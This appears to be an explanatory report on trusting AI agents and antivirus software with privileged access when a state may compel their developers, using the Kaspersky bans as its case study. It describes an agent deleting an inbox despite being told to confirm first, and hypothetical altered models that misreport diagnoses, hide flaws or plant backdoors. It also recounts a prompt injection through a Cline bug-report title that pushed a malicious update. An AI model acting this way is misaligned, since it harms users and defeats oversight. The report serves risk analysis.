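# Trusting AI agents with privileged system access when their developer may be compelled by a state

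## What antivirus software and AI agents can do on a computer

Antivirus software searches a computer for malicious programs and blocks or removes them. To do this it needs privileged access, meaning permission to read, change or run things beyond what an ordinary program may do. AI agents are AI models connected to tools such as a command line, files or a browser. They now need comparable access to write software, run servers or handle someone's email. Both kinds of product usually stay connected to the company that makes them. Antivirus developers keep sending out new detection rules, and most agents depend on a model running in a data centre.

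That connection matters when a government has power over the developer. Legal compulsion is a state's use of law to make a developer do something, whether or not it wants to, and a company that has never harmed a customer can still receive such an order. In the best-known case, the US government ordered its civilian agencies in 2017 to remove products made by the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, partly because Russian law might force the company to help Russian intelligence. The difference between exposure and misuse is central to the dispute over that order. Exposure is the possibility that someone could turn a product's access against the customer, given what that access is and who can give the developer orders, while misuse means that someone has actually done so. Exposure depends first on what the product is technically able to do.

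### Why antivirus software runs in the kernel

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It manages how much memory each program uses, checks device drivers, keeps running programs from interfering with one another, and has total control over what happens inside the machine (Geller, 2026). Ordinary applications run outside the kernel, in user mode.

Security companies put part of their software in the kernel so that it can act sooner and better protect itself from malware. When a new program starts, a kernel component can be notified, analyse the program and stop it before it does anything. The Windows expert Pavel Yosifovich told Geller that user-mode software is notified only afterwards. By then, a short-lived malicious program may have finished its work. User-mode antivirus also has no more power than the malware it is meant to stop, so the malware has a fair chance of switching it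 off.

Because security software has privileged access, a fault in it can bring down the whole machine. On July 19, 2024, the US company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its Falcon security product. More than 8 million Windows computers crashed and failed to restart, which disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals. The accident gives a sense of what one company can do through its update channel, the route by which a developer changes software, settings or models already in use.

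Microsoft has since begun moving security products out of the kernel. It told security vendors in *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) that their products would be able to run in user mode "just as apps do". In March 2026, Geller found that the project was still in its early stages. An executive at ESET, an antivirus company working on the project with Microsoft, expected some software to stay in the kernel permanently.

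### What happens to a suspicious file

Antivirus software recognises known malware by its signatures, which describe features that identify a malicious file. The developer writes new signatures as threats appear and sends them to every customer. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft changes how Defender for Endpoint EDR updates are delivered on Windows* (2026), Microsoft can now update the part of its corporate security product that detects and responds to attacks without waiting for the monthly Windows release. Customers who already use Microsoft's update service get the changes automatically.

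A signature cannot catch a program that nobody has examined before, so current products add a check in the cloud. When an employee downloads an unfamiliar program, Microsoft Defender Antivirus first examines the file on the computer, using signatures and small machine-learning models and observing how the file behaves. If the result is unclear, Defender sends metadata (facts about the file, but not the file itself) to Microsoft's cloud service, which often returns a verdict within milliseconds. Defender can keep the file from opening in the meantime. Microsoft says this metadata contains no personal data and that items such as filenames are hashed (scrambled into a code), but its examples of the metadata include the file's path, the address it came from, network connections and geographical location.

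If the cloud service cannot tell from the metadata whether a file is malicious, it can request the file. By default, Defender uploads file types that seldom hold personal information, such as .exe and .dll files, without asking, but it asks the user before uploading a file that probably does hold some. Microsoft then scans the sample, runs it in isolation to see what it does, and releases or blocks it. How-To Geek's *How to Stop Windows 10's Antivirus From Sending Files to Microsoft* explains that samples also help Microsoft write new signatures, which let Defender immediately block the same file on other computers. A customer can refuse to send samples, but Defender still sends metadata about whatever it detects.

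All of this depends on what the developer considers suspicious. A signature is in effect a search term. If the developer wrote one that matched a phrase in a confidential document, the software would find that document as readily as it finds a virus. The consent prompt offers limited reassurance, because the same developer writes the code that displays it. This follows from the design of cloud-connected antivirus software in general, including Microsoft's and Kaspersky's.

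### The parts of an AI agent

An agent's parts can belong to different companies and change at different times, even though it looks like a single product to the person using it.

The client is the part installed on the customer's machine, which passes information to the model and carries out its actions. Anthropic, the US company that makes the coding agent Claude Code, calls this layer a harness, writing in its glossary that "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." A model alone produces only text. When that text contains a request to run a command, the client runs it and returns the result, and the model produces its next request. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists what the client can reach, including the current project's files and, through the command line, "any command you could run".

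The model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Most organizations use a hosted model, which runs on the servers of its developer or another provider and is reached over the internet. The choice of host affects who holds the customer's data. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Amazon is the data processor when a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, but Anthropic remains the processor when the customer uses it through Microsoft Foundry. Microsoft also sells its own agent for repairing server faults, Azure SRE Agent. According to Microsoft's *Data privacy*, the agent uses Anthropic's models by default in most regions and OpenAI's in the EU and the UK, so a customer who signs a contract with Microsoft may also be relying on Anthropic or OpenAI.

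Remotely set configuration is easier to overlook. Claude Code fetches feature flags, which are switches that Anthropic controls from its servers. According to Anthropic's *Environment variables*, for some accounts these flags determine which command-line tool the agent uses on Windows and whether a session starts in a mode where the client doesn't ask before most actions. A customer can turn off the fetching but loses some features. At startup and every hour after that, Anthropic's servers also deliver settings that the customer's own administrators write. According to Anthropic's *Configure server-managed settings*, these settings can include scripts that run on users' machines, although in an interactive session the user has to approve them first.

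Agents can also use credentials, such as passwords, keys and tokens, to get into other systems and connected tools. The cloud provider AWS lists GitHub, Slack, Datadog, Splunk and ServiceNow among the services its DevOps Agent can connect to, which covers a company's source code, internal messages, monitoring data and support tickets. An agent doesn't need kernel access to use these connections, and they let it reach systems where it was never installed.

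### How an agent repairs a server fault

Suppose an online shop starts returning errors at night, and an engineer opens Claude Code on a laptop that can log in to the shop's servers.

The client contacts Anthropic before the engineer types anything. It fetches flags and settings, and by default it sends telemetry, which is data about the machine and its use. Anthropic's *Data usage* says this telemetry covers things such as speed, reliability and usage patterns, but not code or file paths. Anthropic therefore sees little at this stage, but it could affect everything that follows by releasing a new version of the client, changing a flag or rewording a standing instruction to the model.

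After the engineer describes the fault, the model requests the recent error logs, and the client reads them and sends back their contents. This step exposes the most data to the developer, because a hosted model can interpret a log only if the client sends it to the host. Server logs may hold customers' names, internal addresses and sometimes passwords. AWS warns that its DevOps Agent does not filter out personal information when it summarises what it has gathered, and advises customers to remove such data beforehand. A developer that wanted more data could alter the model or its instructions so that it requested extra files, and each request would look like part of the diagnosis.

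Suppose the model's diagnosis is that a recent configuration change cut the shop off from its database. The developer could influence that diagnosis too. An altered model could name the wrong cause, or name the right one but leave out a security hole it found while investigating.

To make the repair, the agent then edits the configuration file and redeploys the service. In Claude Code's manual mode, the client prompts the engineer for approval before each edit and command. In auto mode, a separate classifier, which Anthropic also supplies, reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones. During the repair, a compelled developer could have the agent add a user account, weaken a firewall or delete records. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it and can restore the file, but it cannot undo changes to remote systems such as databases.

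The agent then tests the repair, and the engineer closes the session. Under its standard terms, Anthropic keeps commercial customers' Claude Code data for 30 days. Some customers can arrange for it to keep none, but for the Fable and Mythos models Anthropic must expressly agree. In every case, it may retain data where the law requires.

Microsoft and AWS run their server-fault agents in their own clouds. Azure SRE Agent separates the model's reasoning from the place where commands run, and another service issues short-lived credentials that never reach the model. Microsoft's *Security overview* describes credential theft as "structurally impossible" under this design. The design is a good defence against a model that an attacker has tricked, but it does much less against an order addressed to Microsoft, which operates all of these components. In late 2026 Microsoft also gave the agent its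 own account identity and extended its investigations to Amazon's and Google's clouds, according to Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent*. In mid-2026 the built-in tools of AWS's DevOps Agent could open tickets and support cases but could not otherwise change a customer's systems. AWS now describes an Ops Agent that applies fixes itself after checking that each one is safe.

### Three harms a compelled developer could cause

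*Collecting data* is the harm that requires the least from the developer, because both products already send data off the computer. An antivirus developer could upload files that have nothing to do with malware. An agent's host could keep, or hand over, what passes through it in ordinary use. The client can also send information without the customer noticing. In mid-2026 an independent programmer took apart Claude Code's client and found a function that subtly altered the characters in a line stating the date, depending on the computer's time zone and the server address in use. The line still looked normal to a reader. Malwarebytes' *Claude Code's hidden tracker was an "experiment," says Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the marker and that one of its engineers described it as an experiment against unauthorised resellers and the copying of its models. Nobody has shown that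 a state was involved, and the marker carried very little information. But the case shows that a developer can add a covert signal to a widely used client and leave it there for months.

The think tank IAPS is more worried about the volume of data an agent can access. Its paper *Kimi Claw* examines an always-on agent hosted by the Beijing-based company Moonshot. It concludes that the national security risks could exceed those of TikTok if many people adopted the agent, because an agent can access a user's whole digital life, while TikTok has access to activity in one app. The paper is about Chinese law and American users, but its technical argument applies equally to a German or Indian company whose agent runs on American servers.

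*Sabotaging systems* covers deleting data, stopping services and planting a backdoor, a deliberately hidden function that gives someone access or changes behaviour without the user's knowledge. The CrowdStrike failure shows the scale of disruption that antivirus software makes possible. In a smaller case involving AI agents, an ordinary attacker hid an instruction in the title of a bug report for Cline, an AI coding assistant, in January 2026. An automated AI workflow at Cline processed the title, and after several further steps the attacker's package went out to users as an official update. It installed a second agent, with full system access, on thousands of machines (Krebs on Security, 2026). A compelled developer would not have to break into the update channel as this attacker did, because it would already own it.

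*Withholding service or updates* requires no tampering. An antivirus program that stops receiving updates keeps running but protects less well as new malware appears. An agent that relies on a hosted model stops working as soon as the host refuses the connection. The harm from losing an agent depends on how far the customer has reorganised its work around it. IAPS expects low prices and a growing number of integrations to make dependence on a service like Kimi Claw difficult to reverse.

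### How the two compare

| | Antivirus software | AI agent with a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Usual access | The kernel of the machine it protects | A user's account or its own, plus every service it holds credentials for |
| Data sent out in normal use | File metadata and samples of suspicious files | Prompts, and the files, logs and command results the model works on |
| How the developer can change it | Signatures, program updates, cloud verdicts | Client updates, flags, instructions, a different model on the server |
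| If the developer withdraws | Keeps running with ageing signatures | Stops at once |
| Normal behaviour | Narrow and repetitive | Open-ended, and different from one run to the next |

AI agents often lack the kernel access that antivirus software has, but their credentials make up for much of the difference in risk. An agent that signs in to a company's cloud account with a valid token can delete a database without special operating system privileges, and the database's records will show an authorised user. Similarly, Jamieson O'Reilly, a security tester quoted by Krebs on Security, said that attackers who gain control of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, can take data out through its existing connections in a way that looks like normal traffic.

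Misuse is also harder to detect in an agent because its legitimate behaviour is more varied. A monitoring system can raise an alarm if antivirus software emails a spreadsheet, but an agent may have been asked to send it. Agents also make mistakes often enough that a developer could pass off a deliberate act as an error. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta, told OpenClaw to confirm before acting and then watched it mass-delete messages in her inbox. This appears to have been a mistake, but a deliberate deletion could have looked the same from the outside. A developer could also blame hidden instructions from third parties, like those in the Cline case.

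Even an agent's developer can struggle to tell a fault from ordinary variation. Between March 4 and April 16, 2026, Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code that worsened its work: it lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that made the agent lose track of its earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to write less. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic admits that users' complaints were at first hard to tell from "normal variation in user feedback". The bug had passed human and automated code review as well as several kinds of test, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. These were honest mistakes, and Anthropic had access to the source code and the servers. A customer looking for a deliberate change made only to its own account would have far less to work with. But users did notice that something was wrong, which suggests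 that a crude change affecting everybody would not stay hidden for long.

### Where the comparison fails

Some agents do not work on the customer's computer at all. When a programmer uses Claude Code on the web, the agent works in a virtual machine that Anthropic manages, which puts a copy of the code on Anthropic's servers. The agent has no privileged access to the programmer's laptop, so the comparison with antivirus software is of little use for assessing the risk of sabotage to the laptop.

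AI agents differ even more from antivirus software when they use an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run on their own computers. If a customer runs OpenClaw, which works locally, with downloaded weights and cuts the network connection, the agent sends no telemetry and receives no new flags or instructions, and the developer cannot switch it off even if ordered to. A model that can restart a failed server will probably still be able to do so a year later, but isolated antivirus software loses value with each new piece of malware unless administrators bring in updates by hand. Microsoft supports such offline updates for Defender on Linux.

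How a model is deployed matters more than which model it is. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, so a company could run it on an isolated machine that Moonshot cannot reach. Kimi Claw offers Moonshot's models from Moonshot's own servers, and has a feature that links an OpenClaw agent on a user's personal computer to those servers. A customer who uses this feature gives Moonshot a continuing connection to an agent that may have broad access to the user's files and apps. Isolation does not remove behaviour that the developer trained into the weights before release, and an offline agent that can run commands can still do damage on the machines it reaches.

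## How Kaspersky was removed and the argument for removing it

### The directive and the statute of 2017

Members of Congress asked about Kaspersky for months before anyone ordered its removal. At a Senate hearing in March 2017, Senator Marco Rubio asked a panel of security experts whether they would be comfortable using the company's products. One expert said Kaspersky was not an arm of the Russian government, while another advised against using its software. In May, the heads of six US intelligence agencies, including the CIA and the NSA, told senators they would not be comfortable having the software on their own computers.

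In July 2017 Eugene Kaspersky, the company's founder and chief executive, wrote to the Department of Homeland Security to offer information and deny any ties with the Russian government. The department replied in August that it would be in touch shortly. The company next heard from it on September 13, when the department issued Binding Operational Directive 17-01, an order that federal civilian agencies must obey. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounted these events in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018).

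The order, *BOD 17-01*, gave agencies 30 days to find Kaspersky products on their systems, 60 days to plan their removal and 90 days to begin it. The text published by CISA, Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, exempts national security systems and certain military and intelligence systems. It also doesn't cover Kaspersky code inside other companies' products, or Kaspersky's training and threat-intelligence services.

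Elaine Duke, the acting secretary, gave several reasons for the order. Kaspersky's software had broad access to federal computers and sent data to servers in Russia or accessible from there. Russia had attacked US government systems and would probably do so again. Company officials had ties to Russian intelligence, and Russian law allowed the intelligence services to demand the company's help. Duke held that these risks existed whether or not anyone had already used the products maliciously. Kaspersky Lab (2017) responded the same day that it had no "inappropriate ties with any government".

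Kaspersky sent a long formal reply in November, and Duke confirmed the order on December 6. By then 14 agencies had reported finding the company's products, and some had already removed them on their own initiative. The federal government's active licences in September 2017 were worth less than $54,000, or about 0.03 percent of the company's annual US sales.

Congress went further within days. Section 1634 of the annual defence law, which President Trump signed on December 12, 2017, barred every part of the federal government from using any Kaspersky hardware, software or services starting October 1, 2018. The statute had no exception for national security systems. It also covered products that Kaspersky had developed only "in part", and so included embedded code, which the directive had not covered.

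### What the courts decided in 2018

Kaspersky filed two lawsuits. In the first, it argued that the directive violated administrative law and the company's right to due process. In the second, it challenged the statute as a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named person or group without a trial. The US Constitution forbids such laws. The district court dismissed both suits in May 2018, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissals that November.

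The government accepted that Congress had singled out Kaspersky, so the case against the statute depended on whether the ban was a punishment. In *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018), Judge Tatel concluded for the appeals court that it was not. In such cases, judges mainly compare the burden a law imposes with the purpose Congress gives for it. If the burden is far out of proportion to that purpose, they may infer that Congress's real aim was to punish. Tatel saw no such imbalance, because the government had a serious interest in protecting its computers and Kaspersky could still sell to everybody else.

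Tatel reasoned that there was a "not insignificant probability" that the products could have compromised federal systems, that an intrusion could have done great damage, and that Congress did not have to wait until it could prove damage. Kaspersky had suggested gentler measures, such as a ban with an expiry date or permission to keep selling if it stopped operating in Russia. Tatel thought these would either protect the government less well or hardly lighten the burden on the company. Kaspersky also asked why Congress had not written a general law covering every security company with servers or business in Russia. Tatel answered that Congress could deal with the most urgent threat first.

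Neither court decided whether Kaspersky had helped Russian intelligence, or how likely it was to do so. The suit against the statute ended before trial, and the appeals court used the record of congressional hearings only to establish what Congress had been told, taking notice of it "not for its truth, but for its existence". When Tatel wrote that Congress had "ample evidence" of an urgent potential threat, he was judging whether Congress had acted reasonably on what it had heard, and the judges did not test that evidence themselves.

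Kaspersky argued in its suit against the directive that Homeland Security had relied on anonymous and uncorroborated sources, which might have led to a closer look at the department's evidence. The courts never reached that argument because they found that Kaspersky lacked standing to sue. Striking down the directive would not have helped the company in practice, since the statute would still have kept it out of federal computers.

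Both sides can overstate these rulings. Kaspersky Lab (2018) correctly said in its complaint that no court had made an adverse finding against it, but the courts had not cleared it either. The rulings also depended on the limited reach of the ban. Tatel compared the statute to "a customer's decision to take its business elsewhere", which does not describe an order forbidding other customers to buy.

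### The 2024 ban on sales to everyone

The Department of Commerce issued such an order six years later. It acted under Executive Order 13873, which lets it block transactions in information and communications technology if they involve a company under the jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary" and pose an undue or unacceptable risk. Commerce's regulations list Russia as one. The Justice Department asked for a review of Kaspersky in August 2021. Commerce sent the company a subpoena in May 2022 and a proposed ban in October 2023, and Kaspersky replied in January 2024 with objections and proposed safeguards.

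Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo signed the final decision on June 14, 2024, and the department announced it six days later. It was the first ban of this kind that Commerce had imposed. The reasons appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024), named after the Commerce office that ran the investigation. They can be set out as an argument:

1. Kaspersky is subject to Russian jurisdiction, so the Russian government can give it orders.
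2. Its software can reach sensitive data on American computers and send that data out.
3. It can also install malicious code or withhold updates.
4. The safeguards Kaspersky proposed would not remove these powers.
5. Therefore, sales of its security software to Americans pose an undue and unacceptable risk.

Commerce had good support for its claim that Kaspersky was subject to Russian jurisdiction. The company that owns Kaspersky's intellectual property is Russian, much of the software is written in Russia, and Eugene Kaspersky, the majority owner, lives there. According to Commerce, Kaspersky did not dispute that it had to comply with requests from the FSB, Russia's security service.

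The claims about access follow largely from how antivirus software works. Commerce argued that Kaspersky could search for sensitive information by changing the indicators that determined what its cloud service, the Kaspersky Security Network, collected. Commerce also warned that Kaspersky could tell Russian hackers which computers were vulnerable and leave the break-in to them, because it knew which programs its customers ran and often learned of new security flaws early. Inspecting Kaspersky's code for malicious functions would not reveal this danger, because the harm would come from how the company used information it had collected in the normal way.

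Kaspersky replied that staff in Russia could see only data that was aggregated or could not be traced to an individual. Commerce pointed out that the licence agreements allowed the software to collect device identifiers, registration data and location, which together could identify someone. It added that Kaspersky's data policies were internal rules that its leaders could change "at will". The second point matters more for a case about compulsion, because a government order could override what a company's privacy policy says it intends to do.

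### Does the conclusion follow?

The first four claims show that Russia could use Kaspersky's software against Americans and that the company's proposals would not have prevented it, but they do not by themselves show that the risk is unacceptable. Microsoft's antivirus has much the same powers, and Microsoft must obey its own government too. If access and jurisdiction were enough to justify a ban, every country would have to ban every foreign antivirus product of this type.

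The argument also needs a premise about what Russia is likely to do. Commerce supplied part of it, stating that Russia had shown both the intent and the capability to sabotage American systems and steal data. It cited the 2020 indictment of six Russian military intelligence officers over destructive malware. The indictment is good evidence that Russia attacks foreign computers, but weaker evidence that it would do so by giving orders to a commercial software company, because the officers were charged as hackers.

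The Commerce Department made a stronger claim in its press release, *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). Elizabeth Cannon, who headed the office responsible for the case, said Russia had "proven" its capability and intent to exploit companies like Kaspersky. On the same day, the department put three Kaspersky entities on a trade restriction list, alleging that they had cooperated with Russian military and intelligence authorities, but it gave no example of this cooperation in the announcement.

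Russia had reason not to use Kaspersky in this way. The company had more than 400 million users worldwide, and one proven case of sabotage could have destroyed its business and deprived Russia of a successful exporter. But a government could limit that risk by choosing a few valuable targets, or could save the access for a crisis in which it no longer cared about the company's sales. A clean record would therefore be only modest evidence of how Russia would behave in a serious conflict. The premise about intent is plausible, but the public text of the determination does not establish how likely misuse was.

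The argument also needs the premise that the expected harm a ban prevents is greater than the cost of switching plus any new risk from the replacement. Suppose switching would cost a government agency $100,000 and a serious breach would cost it $1 billion. Leaving aside the replacement's risks, the agency should switch if the probability of a breach through the product is above 1 in 10,000. A household that would spend $50 on switching and could lose $5,000 should switch if the probability is above 1 in 100. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why the 2017 ban was easier to justify than the 2024 one. The government was protecting its own systems, which were prime targets for Russian intelligence, and it used few of the products.

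Commerce was concerned with harm to the country as a whole, and some of Kaspersky's customers ran critical infrastructure. A successful attack on one of them could hurt millions of people who had never installed the software, so even a low probability of misuse supports banning sales to those customers. This argument is weaker for home users, but Commerce concluded that only a total ban would address the risk. In its public reasoning, it did not estimate the burden on users or compare the total ban with one limited to businesses and infrastructure.

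Commerce also held Kaspersky's safeguards to a demanding standard, rejecting the company's proposals for protecting data partly because none of them, alone or together, was "completely effective". Probably no safeguard could make antivirus software completely safe from its own developer while still letting the developer update it. Applied to all suppliers, this standard would rule out American products as well as Russian ones. It is defensible only for suppliers whose government one already has strong reason to fear, so the argument depends heavily on the designation of Russia as an adversary. A government that regarded the United States as an adversary could make the same argument against an American company, and whether it was a good argument would depend on the evidence about American intentions.

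### Why good software and American staff were not enough

The Commerce Department wrote that the risk depended on whether Kaspersky's products "can be used strategically to cause harm", not on whether they were effective at identifying viruses. This is right about exposure, because software that catches every virus written by criminals still gives no protection against a developer who decides not to flag a particular file. The department also treated the company's skill as part of the danger, because a firm that is good at finding security flaws has more of them to pass on.

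However, the software's quality does affect how much harm removing it causes. Customers who move to a weaker product become more vulnerable to ordinary criminals, who attack far more households than Russian intelligence does. Commerce acknowledged the software's possible benefit to customers but said it would not necessarily increase national security "in the aggregate". That is true, but it doesn't show that the benefit was small enough to ignore.

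Commerce had a stronger objection to Kaspersky's staffing proposals. The company had offered two changes to its US operations and staff to address Russian jurisdiction. Commerce replied that these would do little as long as the US business remained tied to the rest of the company, because employees abroad, including in Russia, would still have access to the technical systems. An American manager in Massachusetts cannot stop an order from reaching an engineer in Moscow. Kaspersky had already moved the storage and processing of threat data from North American users to Switzerland, but that offers limited protection if people in Russia can log in to the servers or rewrite the software that feeds them.

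This reasoning implies that a serious remedy would have had to take control away from people whom Russia could compel. A separate American company with its own engineers, code and update servers might have qualified, although it would have had to maintain the product without help from Moscow. The determination mentions the failure to sever ties with foreign operations as a defect of Kaspersky's proposals but does not state that severing them would have been enough.

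Outsiders cannot fully check how fairly Commerce treated the proposals, because its detailed reply is in an appendix that it withheld for containing "business confidential information". A summary in the National Law Review refers to a redacted version of the appendix. Commerce described the government information it had reviewed as unclassified, so the secrecy doesn't suggest hidden intelligence about Kaspersky. Duke, by contrast, had also consulted classified material in 2017. Still, the public part of the determination often gives only the general reason why a group of safeguards failed, so the fourth step of the argument is the hardest for an independent reader to verify.

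### What the ban covered

The prohibition took effect in two stages. From July 20, 2024, Kaspersky could not make new agreements to supply the banned products to Americans. From September 29 it could no longer send updates to existing customers or operate the Kaspersky Security Network on their computers. From that date the prohibition also covered reselling Kaspersky's software and integrating it into other companies' products, including products sold under another brand. Commerce was particularly worried about rebranded software because its users might not know where the code came from.

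The ban covered antivirus and other cybersecurity products and services, but Commerce exempted threat-intelligence reports, security training and consulting that were purely informational or educational. These exemptions fit the argument, since a written report has no privileged access to the reader's computer. People who kept using the software broke no law, but Commerce advised them to switch quickly and warned that they would bear the risks of continuing to use it. Companies that violated the ban could face civil or criminal penalties.

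Commerce had objected to Kaspersky partly because Russia could make it withhold updates and leave Americans vulnerable to malware. With the September deadline, the US government used its own law to make Kaspersky withhold updates from Americans. Commerce acted publicly, gave more than three months' notice and wanted users to find a replacement, but the technical result was the same for anyone who missed the warning.

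### The switch to UltraAV

Kaspersky announced that it would begin closing its US operations on July 20 because the business was no longer viable, according to International Trade Insights (2024). In early September it made a deal to move its American customers to UltraAV, an antivirus product from the US company Pango Group. Pango's president put their number at about a million, according to Neowin's *Kaspersky users suddenly finding "UltraAV" automatically installed on their PC, here's why*.

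Kaspersky began emailing customers about the change on September 5, but neither the emails nor the accompanying web pages made clear how it would happen. UltraAV told paying customers on its site that they did not need to do anything and that its protection would be active on their devices after the transition. Starting September 17, Kaspersky sent an update that removed its software from Windows computers and installed UltraAV in its place. One user quoted in SC Media's *Kaspersky automatically installs UltraAV, deletes itself on US machines* wrote that they "nearly had a heart attack" after finding an unfamiliar program on their PC.

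The companies defended the switch in SecurityWeek's *Kaspersky, Pango Respond to User Backlash as Transition to UltraAV Nearly Complete*, saying that customers who objected could have avoided UltraAV by cancelling their subscriptions beforehand. Pango argued that most people give little attention to their antivirus software, so requiring an extra step would have left many users with no protection. This reasonable concern supports having a default, but the companies could still have shown a clear prompt, let users decline, and installed UltraAV for anyone who did not respond by the deadline.

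Kaspersky also said that the regulations required it to discontinue its products' functionality. The determination banned updates and the cloud service after September 29, but its public text does not order the company to delete installed copies, and Commerce expressly allowed people to keep using them. The automatic replacement was therefore a choice Kaspersky and Pango made in response to the ban.

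Some users reported that UltraAV caused crashes or came back after they uninstalled it and restarted. Pango acknowledged problems with removal but said they affected only a small number of customers. Nobody appears to have counted how many people had a crash, a lapse in protection or an infection because of the switch, so forum complaints are a poor guide to the total harm.

Pango Group's *Statement on Kaspersky U.S. Customers Transition to UltraAV* (2024) promised comparable protection at the same price. Customers had little basis for judging this, since many had never heard of UltraAV or Pango. Although the ban was based on Kaspersky's provenance, most of its customers did not know the provenance of the replacement. Pango had separated from its parent company, Aura, only on September 3, and UltraAV's scanning engine apparently came from Max Secure Software, an Indian firm that Aura had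 bought.

The switch also demonstrated the power that Commerce had described. Kaspersky used an ordinary update to replace one privileged program with another on what may have been hundreds of thousands of computers, and many owners learned of it only afterwards. This shows that Kaspersky could easily have carried out an order to install something. It isn't evidence that the company would have obeyed an order to spy, because the change had been announced and nobody has shown that it was malicious.

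The arrangement covered only consumer products in the United States, so business customers had until September 29 to choose a replacement, test it and install it on every machine.

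## What the evidence against Kaspersky showed and what critics said was missing

Public debate about Kaspersky has often failed to distinguish evidence of exposure from evidence of misuse. Outsiders can check much of the evidence of exposure in laws, corporate records and product documentation. Evidence of misuse has to show an actual event, such as a search unrelated to malware or a customer's file reaching an intelligence agency. The US government's published reasons for its 2017 and 2024 bans mostly concerned exposure. Almost everything the public knows about misuse comes from unnamed officials who talked to newspapers in October 2017.

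### The intelligence memos

In 2017, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, wrote a memo on Kaspersky. The security expert Schneier (2024) linked to a heavily redacted copy in *2017 ODNI Memo on Kaspersky Labs*, and a reader of his blog transcribed the legible passages. In those passages, the analysts judged that the company's antivirus software risked exposing government and commercial networks to Russian intelligence. They acknowledged that all antivirus software has persistent access to the data on a computer, but Kaspersky differed because Russian law would require it to cooperate with requests for data.

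Both points are about exposure, and nothing in the transcribed text describes a customer whom Russia harmed through the software. The analysts also repeated a 2015 media allegation that Kaspersky had tricked its competitors' products into flagging harmless files, but that would be commercial misconduct with no evident connection to the Russian state. The redacted passages may contain stronger evidence.

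The National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the US agencies, went further in a classified report that it shared with NATO allies in September 2017. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Israel tipped off the NSA* (2017), a reprint of a Washington Post story, the council concluded that the FSB had "probable access" to Kaspersky's customer databases and source code. The phrase could mean that the FSB was able to demand the databases whenever it liked, which would be exposure, or that its officers were already reading them, which would be misuse. The council's reasons for saying "probable" remain secret.

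A later ODNI assessment, *Kaspersky Lab Products Expose US Users' Data to Russian Intelligence Collection* (2023, made public in 2024), again mostly concerns exposure rather than conduct. ODNI wrote that the FSB can legally direct Kaspersky to provide user data, modify its products and search customers' computers. But it also alleged that former Russian intelligence officers at Kaspersky, including the founder and several executives, use their positions to share "identifying client data" with serving officers.

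If accurate, the accusation in ODNI's 2023 assessment is the most serious the US government has published about Kaspersky's behaviour. ODNI gave no example or date, and did not say how many customers were affected or how it knew. The wording could cover anything from identifying a suspected criminal to spying on an American company. Bloomberg had reported in 2015 that some Kaspersky staff used customer data to help the FSB with criminal investigations, and Eugene Kaspersky called the article sensationalist. ODNI did not make clear whether it meant the same activity or something worse.

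### Links to the FSB

Some of Kaspersky's links to the Russian state are on record. Eugene Kaspersky attended an institute that trained intelligence officers and served in the Defence Ministry, as the New York Times noted in *How Israel caught Russian hackers scouring the world for U.S. secrets* (2017), which ran under that title in the Anchorage Daily News. The company also needs an FSB licence because it handles encrypted information. Andrei Soldatov, who studies Russian surveillance, told the Washington Post that such a licence makes a company "completely transparent" to the FSB, but this is his inference. The company answered that it encrypts customer data passing through its Russian servers and does not decrypt it for the government.

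In July 2026, Reuters reported that Denis Obrezko, a Russian facing hacking charges in the United States, had been a senior specialist at Kaspersky from 2017 to 2019. The report, published in The Jerusalem Post as *Alleged Russian cyber spy in Boston worked for Kaspersky, source, documents show*, relied on leaked salary records and a former colleague. Kaspersky confirmed that someone of that name had worked there in those years. US prosecutors say Obrezko worked at the FSB for the five years before he joined Kaspersky. A week before the report, he had pleaded not guilty in Boston to taking part in a hacking campaign against Western organizations, after Thailand extradited him (Raymond, 2026, *Russian man pleads not guilty in US cyber espionage case*).

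Kaspersky apparently hired an FSB officer in the same year it was assuring Americans of its independence. This makes it more plausible that the FSB had friends inside the company, but it does not show that any of them accessed customers' data. Reuters could not find out what Obrezko did at Kaspersky, the alleged hacking began in 2023, and prosecutors attribute it to another firm, Yutek-NN. People also commonly move between spy agencies and security companies in other countries. Several of the Western experts who took sides in the Kaspersky dispute had worked for the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, or its British counterpart, GCHQ.

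Uren (2025), in *When the Chips Were Down, Russian Cybersecurity Picked a Side*, summarises research by the think tank CNA, which found that Kaspersky and two other Russian security firms grew closer to the state after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and that all three made record profits in 2024. These findings weaken the argument that Russia would not risk such a successful exporter. The United States and Western Europe provided more than 60 percent of Kaspersky's sales in 2017, but a company that can set profit records while losing the American market probably has less to fear from a scandal.

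### What the newspapers reported in October 2017

Lubold and Harris (2017) broke the story in the Wall Street Journal with *Russian Hackers Stole NSA Data on U.S. Cyber Defense*. They reported that hackers working for Russia had stolen details of how the NSA breaks into foreign networks, after an NSA contractor took the material home. The hackers "appear to have" picked out the contractor because his Kaspersky software had identified the files. Lubold and Harris cited unnamed people with knowledge of the matter.

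Court records support part of this account. Nghia Hoang Pho, who turned out to be an NSA employee, not a contractor, developed hacking tools for the agency and kept top-secret material at his Maryland home from 2010 to March 2015. He was sentenced to 66 months in prison. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Prison for Willful Retention*, officials said his conduct had forced the NSA to abandon important initiatives, but they didn't mention Russia or Kaspersky. Krebs (2017) made that connection based on press reports that US intelligence officials believed Russian hackers had taken the data from Pho's computer. The public record therefore confirms that the files were kept in an unsafe place, but the claims about the theft and Kaspersky's part in it come from unnamed officials.

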